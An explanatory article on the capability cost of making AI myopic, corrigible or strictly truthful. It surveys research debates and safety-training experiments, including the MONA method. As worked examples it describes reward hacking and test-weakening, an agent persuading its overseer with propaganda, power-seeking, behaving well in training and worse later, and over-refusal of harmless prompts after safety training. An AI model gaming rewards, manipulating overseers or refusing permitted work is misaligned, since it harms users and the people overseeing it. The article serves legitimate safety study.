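# What myopia, corrigibility and strict truthfulness cost in AI capability

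## What are myopia, corrigibility and strict truthfulness, and what counts as a cost?

Myopia, corrigibility and strict truthfulness are properties that AI safety researchers have proposed for AI systems. A myopic system puts weight only on near-term reward. A corrigible system lets the people responsible for it correct it, change its goals or shut it down, without resisting or manipulating them. A strictly truthful system states nothing false. Each property rules out some harmful behaviour but also some useful behaviour, such as planning for distant payoffs, acting without waiting for people, or answering when unsure. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax, or safety tax. It covers whatever performance, money or time a developer gives up to add a safety property, compared with a baseline of the same system without it.

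### Three narrow targets

Suppose a gardener's pay depends only on how a flower bed looks this evening. The gardener may know exactly what a bulb becomes in April, but fills the bed with cut flowers and plants no bulbs because the spring display earns nothing. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on a myopic training method, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) make the same point about AI: a myopic agent can know how to set up a later payoff and still have no incentive to do so. However, short-sighted training doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Language models learn to predict one fragment of text at a time, and they still write coherent paragraphs.

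Suppose a user tells a corrigible travel assistant to stop halfway through booking a family holiday. The assistant stops, even if the cheap fares will be gone by morning, and it does not hide the cancel button or invent a penalty to change the user's mind. Researchers define corrigibility differently. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Nate Soares and colleagues set out a broad definition in 2015, which also required agents to avoid deception, preserve safety measures such as a shutdown button, and repair them if they break. The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses a narrower one, in which the agent shuts down when someone presses the button and does not try to prevent or cause the press. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, asks that a corrigible goal allow changes requested through designated channels. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the ban on causing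 a shutdown request, because an agent may do well to encourage shutdown when its own actions would lead to catastrophe. Any figure for the cost of corrigibility therefore applies to one definition, and a broader definition rules out more behaviour.

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot when the last bus leaves. The timetable changed recently, and the chatbot can only guess. A strictly truthful chatbot can abstain by answering "I don't know", or hedge by saying that 23:40 was the time in the old timetable. It cannot state 23:40 as a fact, even though the guess may well be right.

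*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a truthful system, which states only what is true, from an honest one, which states only what it believes. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a standard because checking it requires no theory of what an AI "believes", and because a system under pressure to make false statements could pass an honesty check by coming to believe them. Since perfect truthfulness is impossible in practice, they propose a ban on "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that an AI system of the day should have recognised as too likely to be false. A system can always comply with such a rule by not answering, so much of the rule's cost will be missing answers.

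Full alignment is a broader goal than any of these properties. *Truthful AI* defines an aligned system as one motivated to help a person achieve their goals, so a designer has to convey those goals in training. Farquhar and colleagues note that open-ended settings like dialogue are so complex that designers struggle to write down a reward that matches their intention. The narrower properties avoid part of this difficulty. Evans and colleagues call truthfulness "a clearer and narrower objective than alignment" and suggest it as a stepping stone. Corrigibility lets a designer start with an imperfect goal and fix it later, which matters because, as Hudson observes, many half-learned goals give an AI an incentive to avoid further changes. Myopia removes the incentive for harmful plans that unfold over many steps, which are harder to detect than a single bad action. The narrower properties do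 not guarantee good results, however. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) shows that corrigibility and net benefit to humans are logically independent, so an agent can have either one without the other.

### Reward, policy and horizon

Most of the theory about these costs uses terms from reinforcement learning, a family of training methods in which a system tries actions, receives scores and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. The system is called the agent, its situation at a given moment is the state, and the score for an action is the reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state the agent might meet. Training searches for a policy that earns a lot of reward.

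Ordinary reinforcement learning counts future reward as well as present reward, usually at a reduced rate. The discount factor, written $\gamma$, sets the rate. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward one step away counts for 90 per cent of its face value and a reward ten steps away for about 35 per cent. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, known as the Q-value, is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

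Here $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $V(s')$ is the expected total discounted reward from $s'$ onwards under the agent's policy. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over possible outcomes.

In an invented example, the gardener can grow cut flowers, which earn 5 points tonight and nothing afterwards, or bulbs, which earn 1 point tonight and 10 at the next step, in spring. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, the bulbs are worth $1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10$, twice as much as the cut flowers. With $\gamma = 0$ they are worth 1, so the gardener chooses the cut flowers. The two options are worth the same at $\gamma = 0.4$. Myopia in the strict sense is $\gamma = 0$, which Farquhar and colleagues also describe as an effective horizon of one step. The optimisation horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count when training reinforces an action, and developers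 can set it anywhere between one step and the whole task.

### Why a constraint lowers the score

There is a short argument that safety properties can never be a gain. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total reward of policy $\pi$, let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies the agent could follow, and let $C$ be the smaller set of policies that have the safety property. Then

$$\max_{\pi \in C} J(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi)$$

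because every policy in $C$ is also in $\Pi$. An optimiser free to choose from the larger set can always pick whatever the constrained one picked. The two sides are equal only when some best policy already has the property. The argument covers myopia too, although a myopic agent pursues a different target: whatever policy it ends up with is still a member of $\Pi$, so on the long-run total it cannot beat the best long-run planner.

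The inequality holds for perfect optimisers, but real training finds a decent policy and seldom the best one, so a narrower search can sometimes find a policy that scores higher. More importantly, $J$ is the objective the designers wrote down, which may differ from what people want. For example, a cleaning robot might earn points for a low reading on a dust sensor. It gets 8 points for cleaning the floor and 10 for taping over the sensor, which leaves the floor dirty. A rule against touching the sensor lowers the robot's score by 2 points but gets the floor cleaned. Taping over the sensor is a simple case of reward hacking, in which a system earns high reward through behaviour its designers did not want.

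The same rule could also do harm. If the sensor clogs and the robot isn't allowed to wipe it, the robot will keep scrubbing a clean room. So the inequality doesn't show whether the constrained system serves people better or worse. That depends on how far the reward departs from what they want and how hard the agent optimises it. Farquhar and colleagues argue that when the reward differs from what people want, the highest-scoring policies tend to stray from the designer's intention, and more so as training improves. In one of their experiments, the myopic agent earned less measured reward than the agent it was compared with but did better at the real task. A lower score is therefore evidence of a cost only to the extent that the score measures what people care about.

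### The alignment tax

The idea started as a claim about development time. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017), by the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, compared two imaginary projects to build advanced AI with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep a better than 25 per cent chance of success at alignment, and the other cuts every corner. Yudkowsky held that the careful project would normally take at least 50 per cent longer, or two years longer, whichever is less. He supported this mostly with engineering analogies, such as the almost bug-free code that NASA has produced for some projects at 100 times the usual cost per line. He also listed likely sources of delay, including one that bears directly on corrigibility, which is that people who have to approve an AI's major actions limit how fast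 the project can go. None of this is based on measurements of AI systems, and someone who doubts that AI resembles rocketry has little reason to accept the 50 per cent figure.

Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano described a possible tension between making an AI robustly try to do what its user wants and making it competent, and called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". By then the idea covered lost capability as well as delay.

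In principle, the tax could be zero, in which case an aligned system would perform as well as an unaligned one and nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned one. It could also be so high that aligning a system would make it useless, leaving a choice between unaligned AI and none. LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this discussion, puts the likely tax somewhere between these extremes and describes two responses that Christiano distinguished. One is to pay the tax, which means that companies and governments accept the extra burden and hold a system back until it is aligned. The other is to reduce the tax until developers would willingly accept it, either by speeding up work on kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align.

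"Cost" here still mixes several things. Jan Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written while Leike worked at OpenAI, sorts them by what the developer loses:

- A performance tax is a drop in what the model can do, compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work: researchers' time, computing power, payment for human feedback.
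- A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one aligned well enough to release.

Leike gave rough figures from OpenAI's experience. Developing InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, cost perhaps 5 to 20 per cent as much as developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. The alignment pipeline took about nine months for GPT-3 and, once the tools and data existed, about three months for later models.

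Leike suggested measuring the performance tax as the extra computing power an aligned model needs, when it runs, to match the baseline. This amount converts easily into money. If the model must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100 per cent. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one attempt on the rest, the tax is 30 per cent (Leike writes 40). The measure suits a model that is slightly less accurate than before, but it suits myopia less well, because no number of attempts will recover a strategy that the agent had no incentive to learn. Corrigibility also fits Leike's scheme awkwardly, because time an agent spends waiting for a person's approval comes after deployment and so counts under performance, even though the developer or user loses hours.

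### What training does on the side

A system can do worse after safety training for two reasons. The property itself may rule out something useful, as when a truthful system withholds a guess that would have been right. Or the training may damage unrelated abilities, as when training a model to refuse to explain how to make a weapon also makes it worse at algebra. Better training methods can reduce the second kind of loss but can't remove the first, because it follows from the definition of the property.

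Researchers usually measure the two together, as a change in task scores. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, write the tax on reasoning as

$$T_r = \max\big(0,\; J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\big)$$

where $J_r$ is the model's average score on harmless reasoning tasks, $\theta_0$ stands for the model before safety training and $\theta$ for the model after it. An improvement counts as a tax of zero, though Leike would call it a negative tax. The earlier model matters to the calculation because a weak score may predate the safety training. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which compares the cost across languages, uses an unaligned model as its baseline for this reason: a model that serves speakers of one language badly may have served them badly all along.

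Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the drop in accuracy in reasoning models, language models that write out long chains of steps before they answer. They took s1.1-32B, an openly available model, and trained it further on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. They tried two sets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a flat refusal, while SafeChain uses long chains of reasoning. The accuracy figures are averages over three tests of mathematics and science.

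| Model | Reasoning accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 40.76 | 16.70 |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.40 | 60.40 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.49 | 0.80 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.31 | 30.80 |

DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by 30.91 points and left the model worse at reasoning than before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.09 points, but it removed only about half of the harmful answers, so the two runs did not make the model equally safe. Some of the test scores are noisy because the tests are small. The 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, has 30 problems, and under DirectRefusal the model's correct answers fell from 12 to 4. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, its score fell from 91.6 to 48.8 per cent, a drop far too large to be chance.

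Results on two other models suggest that much of the loss comes from the training rather than from refusal itself. Training LIMO32B on SafeChain lowered its accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by about 8 points, while its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent. The same data lowered a DeepSeek model's accuracy by only 1 point. Huang and colleagues conjecture that the drop was smaller because another DeepSeek model had generated the SafeChain examples, so they resembled text this model already produced. But the DeepSeek model's share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent.

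Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable, at least when safety training follows reasoning training. Later work makes that doubtful. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several ways to reduce the loss, including freezing the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. At each training step, Sun and colleagues compute one change that improves safety and another that improves reasoning, then subtract any part of the safety change that would lower the reasoning score. In theory, this removes the loss to a first approximation, and the remainder shrinks as the steps get smaller. Their method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on safety tests from 44.03 to 92.80 and lowered its average on mathematics, coding and knowledge tests from 65.50 to 64.82. An earlier method, STAR-1, lowered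 that second average to 61.46. With Sun and colleagues' method, a 14-billion-parameter model gained half a point of capability, and the largest model, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.34 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

Sun and colleagues describe the tax as effectively eliminated, which is a little generous. Their method also trains the model on reasoning problems, and this extra practice, which the baseline did not get, may hide some of the damage. Their formula leaves out the increase in refusals of harmless prompts that merely look dangerous, which users would notice. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.67 per cent of these prompts, and the safety-trained one refused 47.67 per cent. Adding similar harmless prompts to the training reduced this to 22.33 per cent, still nearly five times the baseline.

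An average can also hide large losses on particular tasks. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers about company filings, with one answer in each pair marked as better, and repeated the run eight times. Accuracy at extracting specified facts from a passage fell by 0.55 points, which was not a meaningful change by Yuan's statistical test. Accuracy fell by 3.52 points at writing structured commands for software tools and by 30 points at sorting queries into five categories. In most of the training pairs the better answer was long analytical prose, while the sorting task requires only a label, so the model may have learned a style that lowered its accuracy on that task. Yuan reports this mismatch but does not claim that it caused the drop, and three tasks on one small model could not establish that it did.

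Yuan's study also shows that exact-match scoring can overstate a loss of accuracy. Most of the apparent collapse on the fact-finding task was a change in answer format. Partway through training, accuracy was 61.6 per cent under exact-match scoring, but 98.8 per cent when "Item 1" and "1" counted as the same answer.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate safety, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together and not assuming that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable. That seems right, given how varied these results are. But all of these experiments trained models to refuse requests or to prefer some answers over others. None of them shortened a model's optimisation horizon, required it to accept shutdown, or penalised it for stating falsehoods. They show how much damage careless fine-tuning can do and how much of it a better method can avoid, which is useful to know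 before measuring any safety property. They don't show how much myopia, corrigibility or strict truthfulness would reduce capability, and better training may not avoid all of that reduction. For example, an agent that has to wait for a person's approval loses that time however it was trained.

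## What does an agent lose if it is trained only on near-term reward?

Some of the cost of myopia comes from the objective itself. An ordinary agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, while a myopic agent's discount factor of zero leaves only the immediate reward:

$$a_{\text{ordinary}} = \arg\max_a \big(r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\big) \qquad\qquad a_{\text{myopic}} = \arg\max_a\, r(s,a)$$

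Suppose a robot that delivers parcels in an office tower has two options at the start of a shift. It can deliver one extra parcel and earn 1 point, or it can spend the time mapping the lifts. Mapping earns nothing now, but it lets the robot deliver three extra parcels on the next shift, for 3 points. An ordinary agent maps the lifts whenever its discount factor is above one third. A myopic agent delivers the extra parcel and, if a point next shift is worth as much as a point now, ends up 2 points worse off. A more intelligent myopic agent would make the same choice, because it would still ignore the next shift's reward.

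Few developers want an agent this limited, so most proposals for myopic training add an approval reward. The overseer, the person or system that judges the agent's actions, scores each action by how much later benefit it expects the action to bring, without waiting to see the outcome. The MONA method of Farquhar and colleagues works this way. If the overseer expects no later benefit from A, the robot takes B only when the overseer forecasts a later benefit above 1 from B.

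| Overseer's forecast for B | Total score of A | Total score of B | Robot's choice | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | A | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | A | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | B | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | B | 0 |

The loss therefore comes from value the overseer fails to foresee, and only when the mistake changes which action ranks first. If the overseer foresees just half of B's benefit, the top-ranked action stays the same and the robot loses nothing.

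Suppose B means reprogramming the parcel scanner so that three parcels still sitting in the depot register as delivered on the next shift. The ordinary agent takes B because the recorded reward is still 3 points. An overseer who sees the robot open the scanner expects no benefit and gives a forecast of zero, so the myopic robot delivers its one parcel. Approval blocks plans the overseer sees no good in, which prevents this kind of tampering but also rules out good plans the overseer doesn't understand.

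Mistakes can add up over a long task. If every score the overseer gives is within $\varepsilon$ of the action's true long-run value, the robot's choice at any one step is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best choice. The loss reaches $2\varepsilon$ when the overseer underrates the best action by $\varepsilon$ and overrates another by the same amount. Over an unlimited number of steps, the discounted loss is at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $20\varepsilon$ with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $200\varepsilon$ with $\gamma = 0.99$. These are worst cases, but they show why oversight that is good enough for short tasks may be too poor for long ones.

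An agent loses less if its horizon is longer than one step. For a steady stream of reward, the share of discounted value that arrives after the first $H$ steps is $\gamma^H$. An owner who discounts by 5 per cent a year places 95 per cent of the value after the first year but only about 0.6 per cent after the first century. This owner would lose almost nothing from a ban on planning more than a century ahead, but could lose a lot from a one-year limit. The loss from a one-year limit need not be large, because a short-sighted agent still collects whatever later rewards happen to come its way. Customers would pay for better planning at every scale from minutes to years, even though, as defenders of limited horizons sometimes point out, nobody today would pay for an AI that plans billions of years ahead. A three-month plan is already long enough to do serious harm.

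### A perfect overseer would remove the loss

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the true long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. If the overseer could score each action at exactly $Q^*(s,a)$, the myopic agent would choose the action with the highest score. A perfectly trained ordinary agent would choose the same action, so myopia would not reduce capability.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made this point in 2020, in the course of arguing against myopic training, and showed that the equivalence also runs the other way. Take any scoring rule $M(s,a)$ that an overseer might use and define a reward

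$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

An ordinary agent that maximises $R$ over the long run has $M$ as its optimal Q-function, so it learns the same policy as a myopic agent trained on $M$. In the parcel robot example, suppose that $\gamma = 1$ and the overseer foresees everything, so that $M$ is 1 for A and 3 for B. The best available score on the next shift is 0 after A and 3 after B. The formula then gives a reward of $1 - 0 = 1$ for A and $3 - 3 = 0$ for B, which are the immediate rewards in the original problem. If the overseer scores B at only 0.8, the formula gives B a reward of $0.8 - 3 = -2.2$. Training a myopic robot on that forecast has the same effect as training a far-sighted one with a reward of $-2.2$ for drawing a map.

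With perfect scores, the overseer does the planning instead of the agent. In ordinary training, the overseer only needs to recognise a good result when it arrives, and the agent works out which of its actions led to it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this credit assignment. Under myopic training, the overseer has to assign credit in advance.

The agent may also do some of the far-sighted reasoning itself. Working out distant consequences helps it predict a score that reflects them, so training on a far-sighted overseer's scores encourages the agent to learn this reasoning. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who otherwise defended myopic training against Ngo, agreed. Both distinguished myopic training, which describes the feedback, from myopic cognition, which would describe how the trained system makes decisions.

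However, the equivalence concerns the best policy under each objective, not how hard that policy is to learn. Shah noted that approval gives the learner a fixed target to copy, while an agent that learns from the equivalent reward has to redo the credit assignment. Ngo accepted that simply converting approval into reward would make training worse. Another participant observed that the formula works even for scores drawn at random, so it doesn't show that an agent is a long-term planner. Whether approval is safer than reward depends on how real overseers give approval.

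### The dispute over the overseer's burden

Ngo's main objection was that real overseers can't score actions well enough in advance. Engineers trained AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, using a simple rule for deciding who had won. If they had needed to score each move on its merits, Ngo estimated, the project would have taken years or decades longer, because nobody understood the game well enough. In Ngo's view, an overseer who scores actions in advance has to foresee every mechanism the agent should learn to use, and so has to be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps much more.

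That claim is somewhat too strong, because approval only has to rank the actions correctly. A manager can tell that mapping the lifts is more useful than delivering one more parcel without knowing how the robot stores its maps. But in Go, ranking the moves is the whole difficulty, and the same is probably true of much of the scientific and commercial work that people want AI to do better than they can.

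Ngo also gave the example of an agent that sends an email, where nobody can tell whether the email was good until the reply comes. In ordinary training, the overseer can give zero reward at first and reward the agent when the reply arrives, and the learning algorithm credits that reward to the email. A myopic agent's overseer has to judge the email when it is sent. Likewise, people judge a speech better after seeing how the audience reacted, and a business idea better after someone has tried it.

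Shah answered that the overseer could wait too. Many reinforcement learning algorithms don't use their rewards until a run has finished, so the overseer could watch the whole run and then approve or disapprove of each action separately. Ngo named this semi-myopia and agreed that it would recover some of the lost performance. However, it weakens the protection. Suppose the agent sends a series of emails that gradually persuades the overseer that a worthless project is a triumph. Looking back, the overseer will approve of every email, and training will reinforce them all, much as if the agent had received one large reward at the end.

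Ngo doubted that refusing to look ahead would prevent this either. *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts one of Ngo's examples, in which an agent is writing a novel that contains propaganda in favour of AI. Reading the propaganda may persuade the overseer to approve, but an overseer who doesn't read it will be worse at predicting how the novel will turn out, and so worse at scoring it. An overseer who disapproves by default limits the agent to actions whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes this as a trade-off between how much information the overseer gets and how competitive the agent is.

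Ngo thought it unlikely that an overseer's predictions could be detailed enough to judge good plans but too coarse to reproduce the propaganda, because engineering usually depends on finer detail than persuasion does. To approve of making a particular bolt for a rocket, an overseer has to predict that the rocket will need that bolt months later. Anyone who can predict an agent's future work that closely can probably also reconstruct its manipulative passages. This seems right for an overseer who imagines the whole finished product. The argument is weaker where people can check a plan in pieces, as engineers do when they test a bolt against a specification, although somebody still has to write the specification.

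Shah granted that approval is harder to give than reward, but argued that small errors in a reward function can make a catastrophic policy optimal, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. For example, an agent trained on the score of a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly and hit the same targets instead of finishing the race. A person judging its actions one at a time would not have approved of the circling.

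Ngo replied with the example of an agent that collects berries. If the overseer approves of whatever seems likely to lead to more berries, the agent will learn to gather power and resources, just as it would if it were rewarded for berries. Shah responded that the overseer would see the agent trying to take over the world and disapprove. Ngo pointed out that an overseer who noticed this could also penalise it under ordinary training. Their remaining disagreement was largely about psychology. Shah thought that people are better at judging actions than at assigning rewards, since they mostly act on habits and rules of thumb and seldom calculate outcomes. Ngo thought that people naturally think in terms of outcomes, and that an overseer would have only outcomes to judge by on any task where an AI had to find new strategies.

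Ngo also thought tampering with the reward mechanism was a minor concern during training, because an agent was unlikely to stumble on a way to do it. That prediction depends on how accessible the mechanism is. Farquhar and colleagues later built environments where ordinary agents do find ways to earn reward they should not have, and the benefit of approval is much easier to see there.

Shah's other reply was that the overseer need not be an unaided person. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones for copies of the current AI system to answer, and the person and copies together oversee the training of the next version. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, so each debater is overseen by the judge and its opponent together. The overseer in these schemes is stronger than the agent but slow and resource-intensive, and the agent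 learns to do the same work quickly. It can exceed human ability this way, but never the overseer's.

Some theory supports this hope. The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest that Shah edited, covered an analysis in which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger modelled the human overseer as a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. With perfectly trained AI assistants, various forms of amplification let such an overseer solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Researchers expect that class to contain far harder problems than the overseer could solve alone. But Shah cautioned that real models never reach perfect training and that people cannot solve every polynomial-time problem, and he compared the result to a proof that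 an algorithm works under ideal conditions. The result shows that amplification has no low inherent limit on the problems it can solve, but it doesn't estimate the resources a real amplified overseer would need. Ngo expected evaluation to require by far the most resources of any part of amplification.

Ngo concedes that ordinary training loses much of its advantage over myopic training if algorithms are bad at tracing results back to much earlier actions. A second concession is that developers can't wait for the outcome of a plan that takes decades, so every training method has to rely on someone's forecast. Myopic training should therefore lose the most capability when results arrive soon enough to train on but are too far ahead for the overseer to predict. Typical examples would be a reply to an email after an hour or a product launch after a month.

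### Imitating a far-sighted planner

To avoid having an overseer judge the consequences of an agent's actions, Hubinger proposed in 2021 that the agent's only goal at each step should be to produce the action that a far-sighted and trustworthy reasoner would have produced. A chess apprentice trained this way would earn a point for each move that matches a grandmaster's. If the grandmaster gives up a queen to win twenty moves later, the apprentice gives up the queen too and earns the point at once. The apprentice may have to understand the twenty-move plan to predict the move, but its reward doesn't depend on whether the plan works. Hubinger argued that an agent like this could even run a company well.

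Hubinger's usual candidate for the reasoner was HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". In this imaginary arrangement, a person answers a question with help from other people, each of whom has helpers of their own, and so on without end. Nobody can run HCH directly, so the proposal needs a fast imitator.

Yudkowsky objected that if an AI designs a tiny machine that does something useful over hours and days, the design itself reflects reasoning about those hours and days, whatever the parts of the AI that produced it are like. Yudkowsky also endorsed another participant's summary that an AI whose plans succeed at having specific, far-reaching effects must have reasoned about far-reaching effects. Hubinger agreed that any competitive myopic agent would have to understand long-term reasoning completely. Hubinger denied only that such an agent would have long-term goals of its own, which would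 give it a motive to deceive.

The two sides accept that short-sighted parts can't produce far-sighted work unless something supplies the foresight, but they disagree about whether an agent can use foresight without acquiring goals that depend on it. Critics in the same discussion argued that an imitation good enough to copy the reasoner's planning will also copy any tendency the reasoner has to deceive. Hubinger proposed imitating only a reasoner that would not deceive anyone. That answers the safety objection, but it limits the agent's ability to whatever the trusted reasoner can do, and Hubinger conceded that HCH is probably not capable enough for the most demanding tasks. Hubinger suggested more powerful objectives to replace it but did not show how well an agent trained on them would perform.

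Copying also introduces errors. Suppose an imitator matches the reasoner on 99 per cent of steps, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. It will then complete a 100-step task about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, the figure rises to about 90 per cent. Real tasks usually allow some recovery from mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the problem. Yudkowsky thought that accurate enough copies would arrive only years after someone had built a dangerous AI by easier means, and that imperfect copies would be deadly if people used them for vast amounts of work.

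A discount factor of zero would not be enough to give an agent the indifference that Hubinger needs. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent 1 point when it presses, and takes 10 points from every agent at any time step after the thousandth. An agent with no interest in the future should press. But if it doesn't know which step it is at, and thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is past the thousandth, it expects to lose more than it gains and doesn't press. An agent that doesn't know whether it is still in training could behave well for a similar reason and misbehave later. A developer could therefore give up performance to make an agent myopic and still not get the safety that myopia was meant to provide.

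*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes a stricter kind of myopia. It starts from causal decision theory, under which an agent picks the action that its model of the world predicts will cause the best results. A "lonely" causal agent first edits that model by cutting the last link on every path from its action to another agent's decision or to its own later decisions. It then chooses as if nothing it does could influence anyone, including its future self.

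In one test problem, an agent earns points over several rounds for matching a person's actions. It can correctly predict what the person will do in every round except the last. If the agent gets all the earlier rounds wrong, the person will copy it in the last one, which is worth enough points to make up for the failures. An ordinary causal agent therefore fails the earlier rounds on purpose. The lonely agent treats its early answers as having no effect on the person's final decision, so it has no reason to fail and answers each round correctly.

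The loss of ability is severe, though. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* acknowledges that an agent that assumes it can't influence people "cannot even ask a human to open a door for it". The agent also can't work for a person's approval. If a human overseer scores its answers, it treats the score as beyond its influence, so it is indifferent between right and wrong answers even when it knows which is which. A reader commented that, with a human giving the reward, any random policy would look as good to the agent as the best one. The problem disappears if a fixed formula does the scoring, but this form of myopia rules out the approval reward that kept the parcel robot's losses small.

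Critics made the broader objection that nearly everything an agent does in the real world changes what other people do next, so an agent that consistently assumed it had no influence on people would have to assume it had almost no influence on anything. The proposal addresses this by having the agent make the cuts only when it decides what to do, and otherwise keep an accurate model of the world. The agent keeps its knowledge but still can't act on much of it. The guarantee also depends on the model labelling people as agents. If the model represents a person as a collection of parts, none of which counts as an agent, the agent cuts no links and is free to deceive.

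*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* accepts these limits and argues that such agents can still be competitive as simulators of something like HCH. In the test problem where the agent has to output what HCH would output, there are no links to cut, so it does as well as an ordinary causal agent. But the test assumes the agent already has a good model of HCH. Building that model is most of the work, and the result doesn't show how a myopic system would do it.

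### Dividing long tasks into bounded services

Hubinger's agent gets its foresight from the reasoner it imitates, but foresight could also come from people who do the long-range planning themselves and give AI systems only short, well-defined jobs. One participant in the debate with Yudkowsky described how this might work for designing tiny machines. Engineers could have a computer search all arrangements of 100 atoms for the one that best transmits a twisting force, run another search for the smallest working logic gate, and then rebuild an existing microprocessor design from those gates. Each search would cover only its own small problem, and the engineers would choose the problems.

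*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) developed this idea into a general model of advanced AI. LessWrong defines an AI service, in Drexler's sense, as a system that delivers bounded results for some task using bounded resources in bounded time. An agent with open-ended goals would have no such limits. Drexler argued that a large enough collection of services, including services that build new services, could do everything a single superintelligent agent could do "without sacrificing efficiency or generality". If that is right, limiting each system's horizon takes away almost no capability.

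Drexler used curing cancer as his test case because other writers had warned that an agent given this broad goal might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. He replied that nobody would sensibly treat medical research as one task. Different systems would model biological processes, design experiments and compare funding proposals, while doctors, patients and regulators made the decisions the law already requires of them. Drexler considers this human oversight part of the task rather than an added burden.

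The claim about generality is true largely by definition. Drexler said that "comprehensive" in comprehensive AI services means the same as "general" in artificial general intelligence, so anything useful an agent can do counts as a possible service. The claim about efficiency is empirical, and Drexler supported it with engineering arguments but no measurements. Developers already build complex products from specialised components. For example, a self-driving car that talks to its passengers combines separate vision, planning and speech systems. Drexler noted the criticism that developing many separate systems could be expensive and expected AI to automate much of that work. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that a set of services would match a single agent trained on the whole job.

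In the parcel robot example, a difference could arise if deliveries and mapping go to separate services, each of which finishes its job within a shift. Someone still has to decide whether an hour of mapping is worth more than an extra parcel. If a manager decides, performance depends on the manager's forecast, just as it does with an approval reward. Drexler would answer that further services can advise the manager, since a system able to make excellent decisions could also suggest excellent options, with their expected costs, benefits and risks. That would make the manager's forecast much better than an unaided guess. But the advisory service has to learn which early actions lead to good results later, either from real outcomes or from the judgement of somebody who already knows.

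An AI system could also do the coordinating, and Drexler counted coordinating other services as a service itself. If a coordinator runs a delivery business for a year and its developers train it on the year's results, it has a long horizon even if every system under it works one shift at a time. The business would lose little performance, but it would no longer have the protection that myopia offers against cheating over many steps. Drexler acknowledged that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services working together could develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended.

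## What have experiments with short-horizon training found?

How much capability an AI loses through myopia depends on how well an overseer's forecasts can replace results. The most direct test used MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a training method that Farquhar and colleagues released in January 2025. They built three small environments where an agent can earn extra reward by cheating over several steps, then compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in each.

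### How MONA works

At every step, a MONA agent receives the reward

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward from the task and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval reward. To train a language model this way, developers let it finish the whole task, cut the record into single steps, and add the approval to each one. They then run a standard training update as if every step were a complete task. A reward earned at the second step has no effect on how training treats the first.

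The overseer can put any amount of effort into its forecast. It can ask the agent to explain its plan, consult AI assistants or commission a research project, but it must not look at what happened after the action.

MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to earn the reward. For example, it might weaken a test and then pass it. Under ordinary training, the reward for passing also reinforces the weakening. Under MONA, the agent gets credit for weakening the test only if that step looks good to the overseer. MONA can't prevent a cheat that fits into one step, such as telling a user what they want to hear. The agent also still gains by making its current action look better than it is.

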